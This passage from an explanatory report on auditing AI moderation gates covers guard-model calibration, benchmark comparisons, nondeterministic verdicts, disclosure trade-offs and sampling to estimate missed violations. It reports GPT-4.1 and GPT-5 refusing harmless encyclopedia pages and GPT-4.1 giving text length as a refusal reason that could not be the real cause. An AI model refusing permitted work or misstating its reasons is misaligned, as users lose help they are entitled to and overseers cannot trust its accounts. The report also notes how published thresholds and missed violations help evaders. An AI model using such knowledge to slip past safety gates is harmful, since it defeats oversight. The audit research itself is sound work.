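where n_b is the number of items in group b and N is the total. In the example it is 13.9%. Researchers usually group the items by confidence in the chosen label, whether "safe" or "unsafe", which gives the same result for this table.

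The example is fairly typical of real guard models. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 public test sets. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. The researchers consider anything above 10% poor. For several guards, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most predictions had confidence above 90%.

Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. In a test with adversarial prompts, one guard had an ECE of 3.0% on responses from a Qwen model and 30.1% on responses from a Solar model. Liu and colleagues suspect that some guards do badly on responses from unfamiliar models because their training data came from a single model. Upgrading the model behind a gate could therefore change how well the gate works, even if the gate itself stays the same.

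In another experiment, they replaced each response with a blank space, which can't be harmful, and had the guards classify it. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% when the user's question was harmless, but only 16.4% when it was harmful. The guard was partly scoring the question when it should have scored only the answer, which could lead it to block a proper refusal.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, try to prevent this by reversing the task. Their LLaDA-Guard estimates how likely the text of the response would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe. The score is the difference between the logarithms of these two estimates, so every word of the response contributes to it. LLaDA-Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard.

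#### Correcting overconfident scores

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant T chosen to make the scores match a set of labelled examples as closely as possible. Hu found that Gemma-2-9B needed a T of about 6.2, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.68. Across six general models, temperature scaling reduced ECE to between about a third and a sixth of its original value. Liu and colleagues found a much smaller improvement for WildGuard, whose average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%.

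The difference is probably due largely to the examples used to choose T. Hu split one pool of items in half, chose T on one half and measured the result on the other. Liu and colleagues chose T on a single small test set and applied it to all the other test sets. An operator who chooses T on public data and applies it to live traffic is closer to Liu and colleagues' setup.

Temperature scaling doesn't make a gate better at telling violations from acceptable text. It shrinks the scores but keeps them in the same order, so the operator can still get the same combinations of misses and over-blocking as before, but at different thresholds. A low ECE doesn't imply few misses. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE in Hu's main ranking but missed 54% of violations.

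#### Calibration and the base rate

Even a perfectly calibrated score can become badly wrong when the base rate changes. Lek and colleagues convert their score into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, which is roughly true of many test sets. Under that assumption, a score of 0.9 means that the text is nine times as likely to come from the unsafe group as from the safe one. On a service where 1 in 10,000 exchanges breaks the policy, the same evidence gives

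(9 × 0.0001) / (9 × 0.0001 + 0.9999) ≈ 0.0009.

The chance of a violation is then about 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100. This optimistically assumes that violations and acceptable texts each look the same on the service as in the test. The operator needs the base rate to correct the scores, and estimating it requires someone to look for violations among the exchanges the gate let through.

#### Scores from guards that reason

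Guards that write out their reasoning before answering can produce scores that are hardly usable for setting a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for images and text. The one that outputs only a label had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. For the guard that reasons first, 99.8% of scores were practically 0 or 1, probably because the written reasoning had already determined the answer. When the researchers limited over-blocking to 1%, this guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. The models in gpt-oss-safeguard also reason before they answer, so developers who want to set a threshold on their scores should check for the same problem.

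Operators sometimes send uncertain cases to human reviewers, which helps only if the gate's errors are among those cases. Hu simulated sending the less confident half of all decisions to people. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the remaining half, but for OLMo-2-7B it fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Reviewers who receive only borderline cases don't see the violations that a gate confidently labels safe.

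### Comparisons of guard models

No common standard exists for testing guard models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the company produced with Nvidia, itself a maker of guard models. Published rankings therefore depend heavily on whose definition of harm they use.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tests 14 guards on 79,331 texts. The table lists six of them, with over-blocking rates calculated from the reported recall and precision.

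| Guard model | Parameters | Miss rate | Over-blocking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4 billion | 16% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 23% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 26% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 67% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 75% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 110 million | 84% | 10% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content. A gate that blocked everything would rank first by this measure. Qwen Guard, which did rank first, blocked nearly half of the acceptable texts. Its rank also depends on the researchers' decision to count its third label, "controversial", as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard would have had a miss rate of 53% and ranked tenth.

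The reference labels are a bigger problem. About 85% of the texts, including every safe one, come from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, and their labels come from Perspective API, a comment-scoring service. The researchers called a text unsafe if its toxicity score was above 0.5. The study therefore largely measures how often each guard agrees with another classifier. The toxicity score also averages the scores of a prompt and its continuation, but the study evaluated only prompts, so some guards may have been marked wrong because of text they never received.

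This helps explain the poor result for gpt-oss-safeguard, which caught only 20% of the supposedly unsafe texts from RealToxicityPrompts, but 81% and 83% of those from two collections of plainly harmful requests. But on 11,553 texts that people had labelled, it caught only 36%, so machine labels can't be the whole explanation. The same 20-billion-parameter model has an F1 score of 38.0% in this study and 82.9% in OpenAI's test, which used OpenAI's own policies. A developer with a different policy couldn't predict the model's performance from either score.

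Harsh and colleagues also conclude that larger guards aren't safer, because the correlation between size and recall was only 0.21. But with 14 models, the data are compatible with anything from a modest negative correlation to a strong positive one. *Omni-UBench* reports that larger models generally do better, and *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards, finds that both size and the underlying language model matter. In *TRACE*, YuFeng-XGuard-8B judged responses better than Qwen3Guard-8B, although both are the same size and start from the same family of models, possibly because it was trained on more data. Size seems to help when other things are equal, but guards from different companies usually differ in other ways too.

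Hu compared guard models with general-purpose models on the same texts, half of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 blocked 5% of the harmless texts and missed 35% of the harmful ones, while the general-purpose models blocked 33% and missed 18% on average. ShieldGemma missed 50% of the harmful texts, largely because its policy covers only four types of harm and the test covered more. WildGuard did best overall, blocking 13% of the harmless texts and missing 11% of the harmful ones, but one of the test sets came from the same source as its training data.

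Choosing between two gates with different strengths requires a judgment about costs. Hu adds up the cost of errors as

R = (1 − b) × f + b × k × m,

where b is the base rate, f the over-blocking rate, m the miss rate and k the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. In Hu's test, Qwen2.5-32B over-blocked 18.6% of acceptable texts and missed 8.7% of violations, while OLMo-2-7B over-blocked 9.8% and missed 54.1%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, OLMo has the lower total cost unless a miss is more than about 1,900 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator might well accept that ratio for help with weapons, but hardly for swearing.

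## What an audit of a gate requires

A gate is auditable to the extent that someone other than the operator can check, from evidence, what it did and how often it was wrong. An operator can be transparent, by publishing its policy, and offer explainability, by giving a reason for an individual decision, and still leave outsiders unable to audit its gate. Google, for instance, publishes the thresholds of its filters and can return the scores behind a blocked response, but outsiders cannot tell from either how many harmful responses got through. A gate can also be auditable without being explainable, since an auditor can count a classifier's errors without knowing why it made them.

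### Five requirements

Suppose that on 3 March a chatbot blocks a nurse's question about the highest safe dose of a painkiller. She complains, and in June an auditor tries to find out whether the block was a mistake and how common such mistakes are. The auditor needs five things:

1. A stated policy. This is the text in force on 3 March, and it has to be precise enough for two people to agree most of the time on what it disallows. Without it, nobody can call the block a mistake.
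2. A fixed version of the gate. The auditor has to identify exactly what ran that day, including the word list or model, the prompt, the threshold and the code that normalises the text.
3. A log of inputs, scores and actions. It has to cover the exchanges that the gate let through as well as those it blocked, because that is where the misses are.
4. The ability to run a past decision again. The auditor can then confirm that the log is accurate, or change one word of the question to find out what triggered the block.
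5. Access for someone independent. A person whom the operator doesn't control has to be able to use all of this and publish the results.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, propose ten requirements for tools that measure toxic language, and several are close to the requirements for auditing a gate. They want every result tied to a citable version, a statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying, and continuous audits by auditors independent of its maintainers. They also ask for separate results in each language, which matters for gates too. Their list doesn't include a log of actions, because a measuring tool doesn't block anything.

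When all five requirements are met, the auditor has the evidence, but someone must still label a sample of the live traffic before the auditor can calculate a miss rate. Operators seldom have such labels.

### Four kinds of gate compared

The table applies the requirements to a word list, a moderation service hosted by another company, a publicly downloadable guard model, and a hosted general model used as a judge.

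| | Word list | Hosted moderation service | Open guard model | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated policy | Not in the list itself | Categories, but not always the cut-offs | In the prompt, if the operator keeps it | In the prompt, if the operator keeps it |
| Fixed version | Yes, with a dated copy | Only if the provider keeps old versions running | Yes for the model, often not for the prompt | Only if the provider keeps old versions running |
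| Log | Up to the operator | Up to the operator | Up to the operator | Up to the operator |
| Running a decision again | Exact | Until the provider changes or retires the model | Nearly exact on the same hardware and software | Verdicts can differ |
| Independent access | Only if the operator shares the list | Outsiders can submit texts but not inspect the model | Outsiders can test the model but not the operator's set-up | Outsiders can test the model but need the operator's prompt |

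A word list is the easiest gate to freeze and run again, but an entry doesn't show why it was added. If a list caused ChatGPT's errors over "David Mayer", an auditor who found the name on it still couldn't tell whether OpenAI had meant to protect somebody's privacy or had made a mistake. Outsiders didn't have the list, so they had to infer its contents from error messages.

Hosted services can make it hard to tell which version of a filter was used. Hartmann and colleagues point out that developers reach OpenAI's moderation model through the name "omni-moderation-latest", and OpenAI can change the model behind that name. OpenAI's documentation also gives a dated name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, but this helps an auditor only if the operator recorded which version it used and OpenAI still runs it. A provider can also leave out details that affect the result. Google's Perspective API scored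 only the first 501 characters of each text, so a threat later in a message would not have affected the score, and the published documentation didn't mention the limit.

With an open guard model such as Llama Guard, an auditor can download the same model the operator uses. But the operator writes the policy prompt, and Hartmann and colleagues find that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked models. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open models have performed differently at different hosting companies, probably because the companies format prompts or round the model's numbers differently. The operator's gate may therefore behave differently from the copy of Llama Guard that an auditor tests on their own machine.

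Judge models have the same problem with prompts, and the provider can also change the model. OpenAI warns developers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" to help developers track such changes. A changed fingerprint shows an auditor that the system is different, but it doesn't let the auditor rerun the old one.

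The log depends on the operator in all four cases, because a gate's score and the resulting action often come from different programs. A company that hosts a moderation service can record that it gave a message a score of 0.8, but the customer's code determines whether that score blocks the message.

### Updates that nobody announces

An audit of a gate requires a fixed version, which Perspective API lacks. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered the API free since 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, but it didn't publish a list of changes or let users stay on an old version. It announced updates only in an online group, and warned that it couldn't announce all of them there.

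*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts with Perspective. In RealToxicityPrompts, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 language models in HELM, a public ranking that used Perspective to measure toxicity. Harsh and colleagues took most of their test texts from RealToxicityPrompts, so their ranking of guard models also depends on when Perspective scored those texts.

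A developer who tested an old chatbot before an update to the toxicity model and a new chatbot after it could have reported a large fall in toxicity that came entirely from the update. The retrained model may well have been better, since slurs and coded language change, and Hartmann and colleagues accept that updates were warranted.

As of October 2026, Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw will close it on 31 December. After that, nobody will be able to repeat old measurements or score new text with the model. Hartmann and colleagues have published a fixed record of its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the instructions it gave to the people who labelled the training data.

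In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues tested newer systems on 3,121 Wikipedia pages about 421 social issues, keeping the wording fixed. During the summer of 2025, they submitted the pages to OpenAI's moderation service every week. Every two weeks, they asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, and later GPT-5, to repeat each page, and counted the refusals.

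Refusal rates changed without any announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on a topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the first week of September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the pages on abortion to refusing 20%. These changes involved few pages, because the researchers chose at most ten per topic. The increase for Israel may amount to four pages, and the one for abortion was two. Dai and colleagues mention the war in Gaza and a Texas bill on abortion pills as possible reasons, but acknowledge that they are speculating.

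To check whether chance could explain the change on abortion, they gave GPT-4.1 four of the pages another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular monitoring, which used a single request, had recorded no refusal for that page. An auditor who tests each text only once can therefore mistake chance for a policy change, or miss a real one.

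Most of these findings concern refusals by the models themselves. Dai and colleagues directly tested only one separate gate, OpenAI's moderation service, and it stayed constant between public updates. The study is therefore better evidence of unannounced changes in chatbots than in gates. But it can be hard to tell from outside whether the model or the gate changed. GPT-5 sometimes declined in ordinary sentences and sometimes returned an error code with a message about limited access, which seems to have come from a gate.

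Probing from outside is also expensive. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly runs on DeepSeek and the two GPT models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and repeating each request to measure random variation could multiply that by 100. Because they used encyclopedia pages that a gate should rarely stop, their method can detect over-blocking but provides almost no information about harmful content the gate lets through.

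### Different verdicts on the same text

Even when its version is fixed, a gate that uses a language model can give different verdicts on the same input. The model generates text one token at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so identical inputs should get identical verdicts, but rounding sometimes makes the verdicts differ.

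Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if the program adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the order of some additions depends on the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the logits for one user's text can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

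An AI company gave a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

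Rounding can change a verdict only if the two leading tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 token choices by a small model when it processed inputs alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed 62 times, always where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. For a guard that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", a gap that small corresponds to a score between about 0.49 and 0.51.

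In a coarser number format that is common in deployed models, the shifts were eight times as large, and 99.9% of them were below about 0.375. A shift of that size could reverse a verdict with a score between 0.41 and 0.59. It also changes the score itself, by roughly

Δp ≈ p(1 − p)δ,

where p is the score and δ the shift in the gap between the logits. With δ = 0.375, a score of 0.5 moves by about 0.09, but a score of 0.99 by less than 0.004. This fits *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which found significant variation in probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly any near 0 or 1. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 should expect more changed decisions than one with a threshold of 0.99, unless many of its texts score very close to 0.99.

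Judges that write out their reasoning have many more chances to diverge. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests on maths problems, 53.8% of answers differed in at least one token depending on the batch. Special training cut this to 38.1% but also reduced accuracy somewhat. A different token early in the reasoning can change the conclusion, although it often doesn't.

Most estimates of how often verdicts change come from judges that compare the quality of answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which repeated verdicts matched more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for the same pair. That probably overstates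 the rate for a typical gate, because the answers were deliberately close in quality, their order varied at random, and one of the two models favoured whichever answer came first.

An auditor should repeat a decision several times and compare the log with the majority result, because a single rerun that differs from the log doesn't show that the operator falsified it. Yagubyan needed 11 repetitions, on average, to match the majority result of 50 repetitions with 95% probability. That works for one disputed message but would be expensive for a million.

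The operator should record the policy's version number in the log but keep it out of the judge's prompt, where it can affect the verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant details, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, to the policies given to judges changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

### Equally accurate gates that disagree

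A moderation decision may be arbitrary even if the filter makes the same one every time. Training a classifier involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a starting number called a seed. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) compares moderation models that perform about equally well but were trained with different seeds. If some of them block a text and others allow it, the decision on that text depended on the seed.

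The paper measures this partly by pairwise disagreement, the share of model pairs that give different verdicts on a text. Suppose a developer trains ten models and seven of them block the nurse's question. Of the 45 possible pairs, 21 (7 × 3) contain one model that blocks the question and one that allows it, so the disagreement is 47%. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this disagreement, because two models that each classify 90% of texts correctly can disagree on as many as 20% if they never misclassify the same text.

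Figures from other fields suggest that disagreement between similarly accurate models can be common. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined eight datasets and found that between 4% and 53% of people received conflicting predictions from models whose error rates were within one percentage point of a reference model's. In one dataset on violent reoffending, 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people received conflicting predictions. The range across datasets is too wide to predict what an auditor would find in a moderation gate.

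Judge models from different companies disagree too. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 63% to 88% of items. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that the amount of disagreement also varies by criterion. These judges may not have been equally accurate, so some of the disagreement may come from errors by the weaker judge.

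An auditor who has only the final gate can't detect a decision that depended on the random seed used in training, because running the gate again gives the same result. The operator would have to provide several versions trained with different seeds, or the data and code to train them. This should be affordable for a small classifier or a probe, but it may be unreasonable to ask for an expensive model. Texts on which the versions disagree are good candidates for human review, and some of them will have high-confidence scores.

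### Whether written reasons are evidence

Developers sometimes call a gate auditable if it gives reasons for its verdicts. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. Its guard model reasons in "latent states", lists of numbers that stand in for written sentences, because generating sentences for every exchange would be slow. A separate small model, the audit decoder, turns the exchange and these numbers into an explanation on request. The largest RealGuard model takes 57 milliseconds to reach a verdict, and an explanation takes another 245.

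A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, graded the explanations and rated up to 87.73% of them acceptable. People who checked 386 explanations agreed with its grades 94.8% of the time. But 83.75% of explanations were also acceptable when they came from a decoder that received only the text of the exchange and nothing from inside the guard. An explanation can therefore get a good grade even if it was produced without any information about how the guard reached its verdict. Access to the latent states raised the share by only three or four percentage points, depending on the guard. Qwen3.5-27B had also condensed the texts that the decoder learned to imitate, which may have made it a lenient grader.

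The RealGuard paper says that useful explanations don't establish "causal faithfulness", meaning that the stated reason actually produced the verdict. It also warns that explanations may mislead, for example when a fluent one supports a wrong decision. RealGuard can help a reviewer find the relevant passage quickly by explaining the gate's verdicts, but it doesn't measure how often the gate is wrong in use.

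An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the thing it mentions and running the decision again. Dai and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4.1, which attributed 69.8% of its refusals to the length of the text. When they shortened the pages and asked again, the model still refused some of them as too long. It also gave length as a reason for not repeating "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", yet it repeated a longer page on more than 380 occasions. Length may have contributed to that refusal, but it can't have been the whole reason. To test a gate this way, the auditor needs the original text and a working copy of the gate version that scored it.

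### From score to action

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and their lawyer claims that OpenAI knew the system was "broken", according to a Guardian report cited by Dai and colleagues. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged many of his messages for self-harm, but that the company's systems never ended the conversations. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death.

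If the allegation about the flags is correct, an audit of scores alone would have counted those messages as successes, since the classifier recognised them. An audit of the whole gate would have asked what happened next. Suppose a classifier flags 90 of 100 violations, but the program that receives the flags acts on only 30. The classifier has a miss rate of 10%, while the gate has one of 70%:

miss rate = 1 − P(flag | violation) × P(action | flag and violation) = 1 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.7.

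Messages about suicide don't fit this arithmetic neatly, because a person who describes suicidal thoughts isn't breaking a rule, unlike someone who asks for a weapon recipe. Blocking the message may be the wrong response, and ending the conversation could leave the person alone. The policy therefore has to define what follows a flag, such as a crisis line, a different style of answer or a human reviewer, and the log has to record which of these happened and when. The log should also link exchanges from the same account, since 50 moderate scores over several weeks may be more alarming than one high score.

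Outsiders can seldom reconstruct afterwards what action a gate took. Dai and colleagues identified refusals from lists of typical phrases, and they needed an almost entirely new list when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1. They didn't count responses in which text had been quietly substituted or shortened. They later built classifiers to find such responses, but left them out of their monitoring because the work took too much manual review. An operator's own log would record the action directly.

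### What disclosure could cost

Operators have two serious reasons not to disclose all this. It could help people get around the gate, and it could expose users' conversations.

Some disclosures help evaders more than others. Anyone with a word list can avoid the words on it. Someone with a copy of the classifier and its threshold can test texts without risking a banned account. A list of violations that the gate missed would help evaders even more. But an overall miss rate, a version history or the date of the last update gives them very little. Mistaken blocks are also fairly safe to publish, and publishing them can help correct them. Jigsaw reported that Perspective had scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, and then ran a public competition on the problem.

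The objection is also much weaker against a confidential audit than against publication, because an auditor can examine the threshold and the missed violations without releasing them. The public then has to trust the auditor, which is one reason the auditor's independence matters. Secrecy protects the gate less than it may seem to, because people can already probe it by sending messages and noting which ones get through. Secrecy does make finding out what gets through slower and easier for the operator to notice.

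Privacy is the harder problem, because a complete log would contain people's questions about their health, marriages and crimes. Hartmann and colleagues dealt with a simpler version of this when they published Perspective's scores. They left out the texts but gave an identifier for each one, so researchers can look them up in the original datasets. Private conversations have no public original, so nobody can rerun the decisions unless the operator keeps the conversations, which could do great harm if they leaked.

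Some audits don't require the operator to keep the texts. The operator could instead store a hash of each text, a short code computed from it, with the score, the version and the action. If the nurse still has her question, the auditor can compute its hash, find the matching entry and run the question through the gate again. This works for over-blocking because the people affected have a reason to come forward. To find misses, an auditor needs at least a sample of the actual conversations, because people who asked for disallowed content and received it have no reason to report it.

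## Why missed violations go uncounted

Operators seldom have the labelled live traffic they need to calculate a miss rate. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes an "observability gap" in which operators know what their gate decided but often can't find out whether it was right.

### Review of flagged items

Human review usually starts from a flag. Microsoft, for example, lets authorised employees review content that its classifiers flagged or that belongs to a possibly abusive pattern of use, and confirm or correct the classification.

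In the running example of 10 million exchanges a day, reviewers could measure the gate's precision by reading all of the roughly 5,900 blocked exchanges. But they would learn nothing from this about the 100 violations among the 9,994,100 exchanges the gate let through.

User reports don't reliably show how many violations were missed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to disallowed content. Across Pinterest's policies, this share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

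### Searching at random

The direct way to find misses is to label a random sample of the unflagged exchanges. In the example, the chance that any one of them is a miss is

p = 100 / 9,994,100 ≈ 1 in 100,000.

A sample of n exchanges contains no miss with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0 / p ≈ 300,000.

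Reading 300,000 exchanges at 30 seconds each would take 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person. The operator could spread the work over a month by labelling 10,000 exchanges a day, as long as neither the gate nor the traffic changed much during that month.

Finding one miss doesn't give a usable rate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, set a more practical target, which is to estimate the frequency of misses to within 20% of its true value with 95% probability. This takes about

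(1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p

random labels. In the example, that comes to 9.6 million, almost as many as the exchanges the gate lets through in a day.

The number of labels needed depends mainly on how rare misses are. Wei and colleagues tested their approach on 1.7 million news-site comments that people had already labelled, using a simple keyword filter as the gate. The filter caught only a third of the toxic comments, and 4.1% of the comments it let through were toxic. At that rate, the formula requires only about 2,200 labels. Measuring a bad gate on a hostile comment section therefore takes far fewer labels than measuring a good gate on a service where violations are rare.

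### Sampling where misses are likelier

An operator can save labels by concentrating on exchanges that the gate came close to blocking. Suppose 60 of the 100 misses are among the 100,000 unflagged exchanges with the highest scores:

| Unflagged exchanges | Number | Misses | Random labels for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 100,000 | 60 | about 5,000 |
| All others | 9,894,100 | 40 | about 741,000 |

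One person could label 5,000 exchanges in about a week, but the labels would describe only the high-scoring group. If the operator applied that group's rate to all unflagged traffic, it would estimate about 6,000 misses. If it assumed no misses elsewhere, it would count 60 and put the gate's miss rate at 6.25% instead of 10%.

Weighting can correct this bias. Every exchange must have a known chance of selection above zero, and each miss found then counts as 1 divided by that chance. If the operator labels 10,000 exchanges from each group, a miss from the high-scoring group counts as 10 and a miss from the larger group counts as 989. Averaged over many days, the estimate is the correct 100. But on about 96% of days, the sample from the larger group will contain no misses, and the estimate will average about 60. On most of the remaining days, that sample will contain one miss, which will raise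 the estimate above 1,000.

Pinterest uses this kind of weighting every day. A post's chance of selection depends on its number of views and on a risk score from the company's safety models, with a small constant added so that posts with very low scores can still be selected. Over a year, Dobi and colleagues found that violations were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples weighted by views alone. With the same gain, a chatbot operator would need roughly 26,000 to 50,000 labels, instead of 300,000, to find its first miss.

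Weighting the sample too heavily toward high risk scores makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the score narrowed the 95% confidence interval by about 46%, and weighting by its square narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Weighting by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. With such steep weights, a low-scoring item rarely enters the sample but changes the estimate greatly when it does.

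A poor risk score increases the number of labels needed but doesn't bias the estimate, provided that the weights and labels are correct. In the same simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the score much worse at separating violations from acceptable posts. The interval became 63% wider, but the average error stayed below 0.3%. Wei and colleagues divided content into groups by score and sampled every group. They also found their method unbiased, and it reduced the number of labels needed by up to half in their test.

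### Labels from a language model

Operators can also make labels cheaper by using a language model to produce them. Pinterest does this for its samples and pays about 95% less per label than for human review. Its system processes more than a million items a day, so a large company could obtain 300,000 labels.

The difficulty is that the labelling model makes mistakes too. If it recognises a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable items, the measured frequency of violations is

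measured = r × θ + f × (1 − θ),

where θ is the true frequency. Suppose the model recognises 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of acceptable exchanges. Among 300,000 unflagged exchanges from the example, it would report about 303 violations, of which only two or three would be real.

Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction from medical screening:

θ = (measured − f) / (r − f).

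This works when f is small compared with θ or when the operator knows f very precisely. In the example, θ is 0.001%. To measure an f of 0.1% with a standard error equal to θ, the operator would need correct labels for about 10 million acceptable exchanges.

It takes less work to have people read only the 303 exchanges that the model flagged, which removes most of the false alarms. The operator will still not find violations that both the gate and the labelling model missed. If the two models have similar training data, they may well make the same mistakes.

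Anthropic used a similar two-step check after a lapse of its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the lapse lasted eleven months and that the company disclosed it in August 2026. According to the commentary *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), a setting meant for internal tests had turned off both blocking and the logging of flags. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the conversations it had kept, and people read 62 that the model had flagged as high-risk. They found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help. How reassuring this is about the other conversations depends on how often Claude Sonnet 5 misses such misuse.

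### When experts disagree

All these calculations assume that someone can tell for certain whether an exchange breaks the policy. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) suggests that this can be difficult even for specialists. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people in serious mental-health situations and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

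If two experts have the same error rate e and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e².

Agreement of 71% to 77% then corresponds to an error rate of about 13% to 18% per expert. This conversion is rough. The experts rated a model's answers rather than a gate's decisions, and the answers came from difficult conversations, where disagreement is probably more common than in ordinary traffic.

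Labelling errors can make a gate's measured miss rate much higher than its true one. If a test set has 1,000 violations and 1,000 acceptable texts, and the person labelling it gets 15% of each group wrong, the texts labelled as violations will consist of 850 real violations and 150 acceptable texts. A gate with a true miss rate of 10% lets through 85 of those real violations and nearly all of the 150 acceptable texts, or about 235 in total, so its measured miss rate is about 23.5%. Even a perfect gate would have a measured miss rate of 15%, because the test would count the 150 mislabelled texts it correctly let through as misses.

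A majority vote of three people would reduce the error rate from 15% to about 6% if their mistakes were independent. It helps less when reviewers disagree because the policy is vague. For example, all three may read "encourages self-harm" too narrowly, and a fourth reviewer who reads it the same way won't correct them. Somebody has to decide what the policy means and write it down.

The definition of a violation also affects how many there are to find. In the news-comment data that Wei and colleagues used, at least ten people rated each comment, and it counted as toxic if half of them said so. By that rule, 5.9% of comments were toxic. Requiring more of the raters to agree would lower the number of comments counted as toxic, and so the number a filter could miss.

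At Pinterest, much of the day-to-day variation in the measurements comes from borderline cases and changes in topics, which Dobi and colleagues say matter more than sampling error for many policies. A larger sample wouldn't help with borderline cases, so the company revises the labelling instructions and has experts check selected items.

OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users have the same problem. The company estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, the same as the base rate in the running example, but warned that small differences in measurement could change such figures significantly. It also reported that an update had reduced undesired responses in challenging mental-health conversations by 65% in live traffic, but it didn't publish the rate before or after. The relative reduction could be accurate even if OpenAI's detection missed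 many of these conversations, as long as it missed similar ones before and after the update.

### When nobody may read the text

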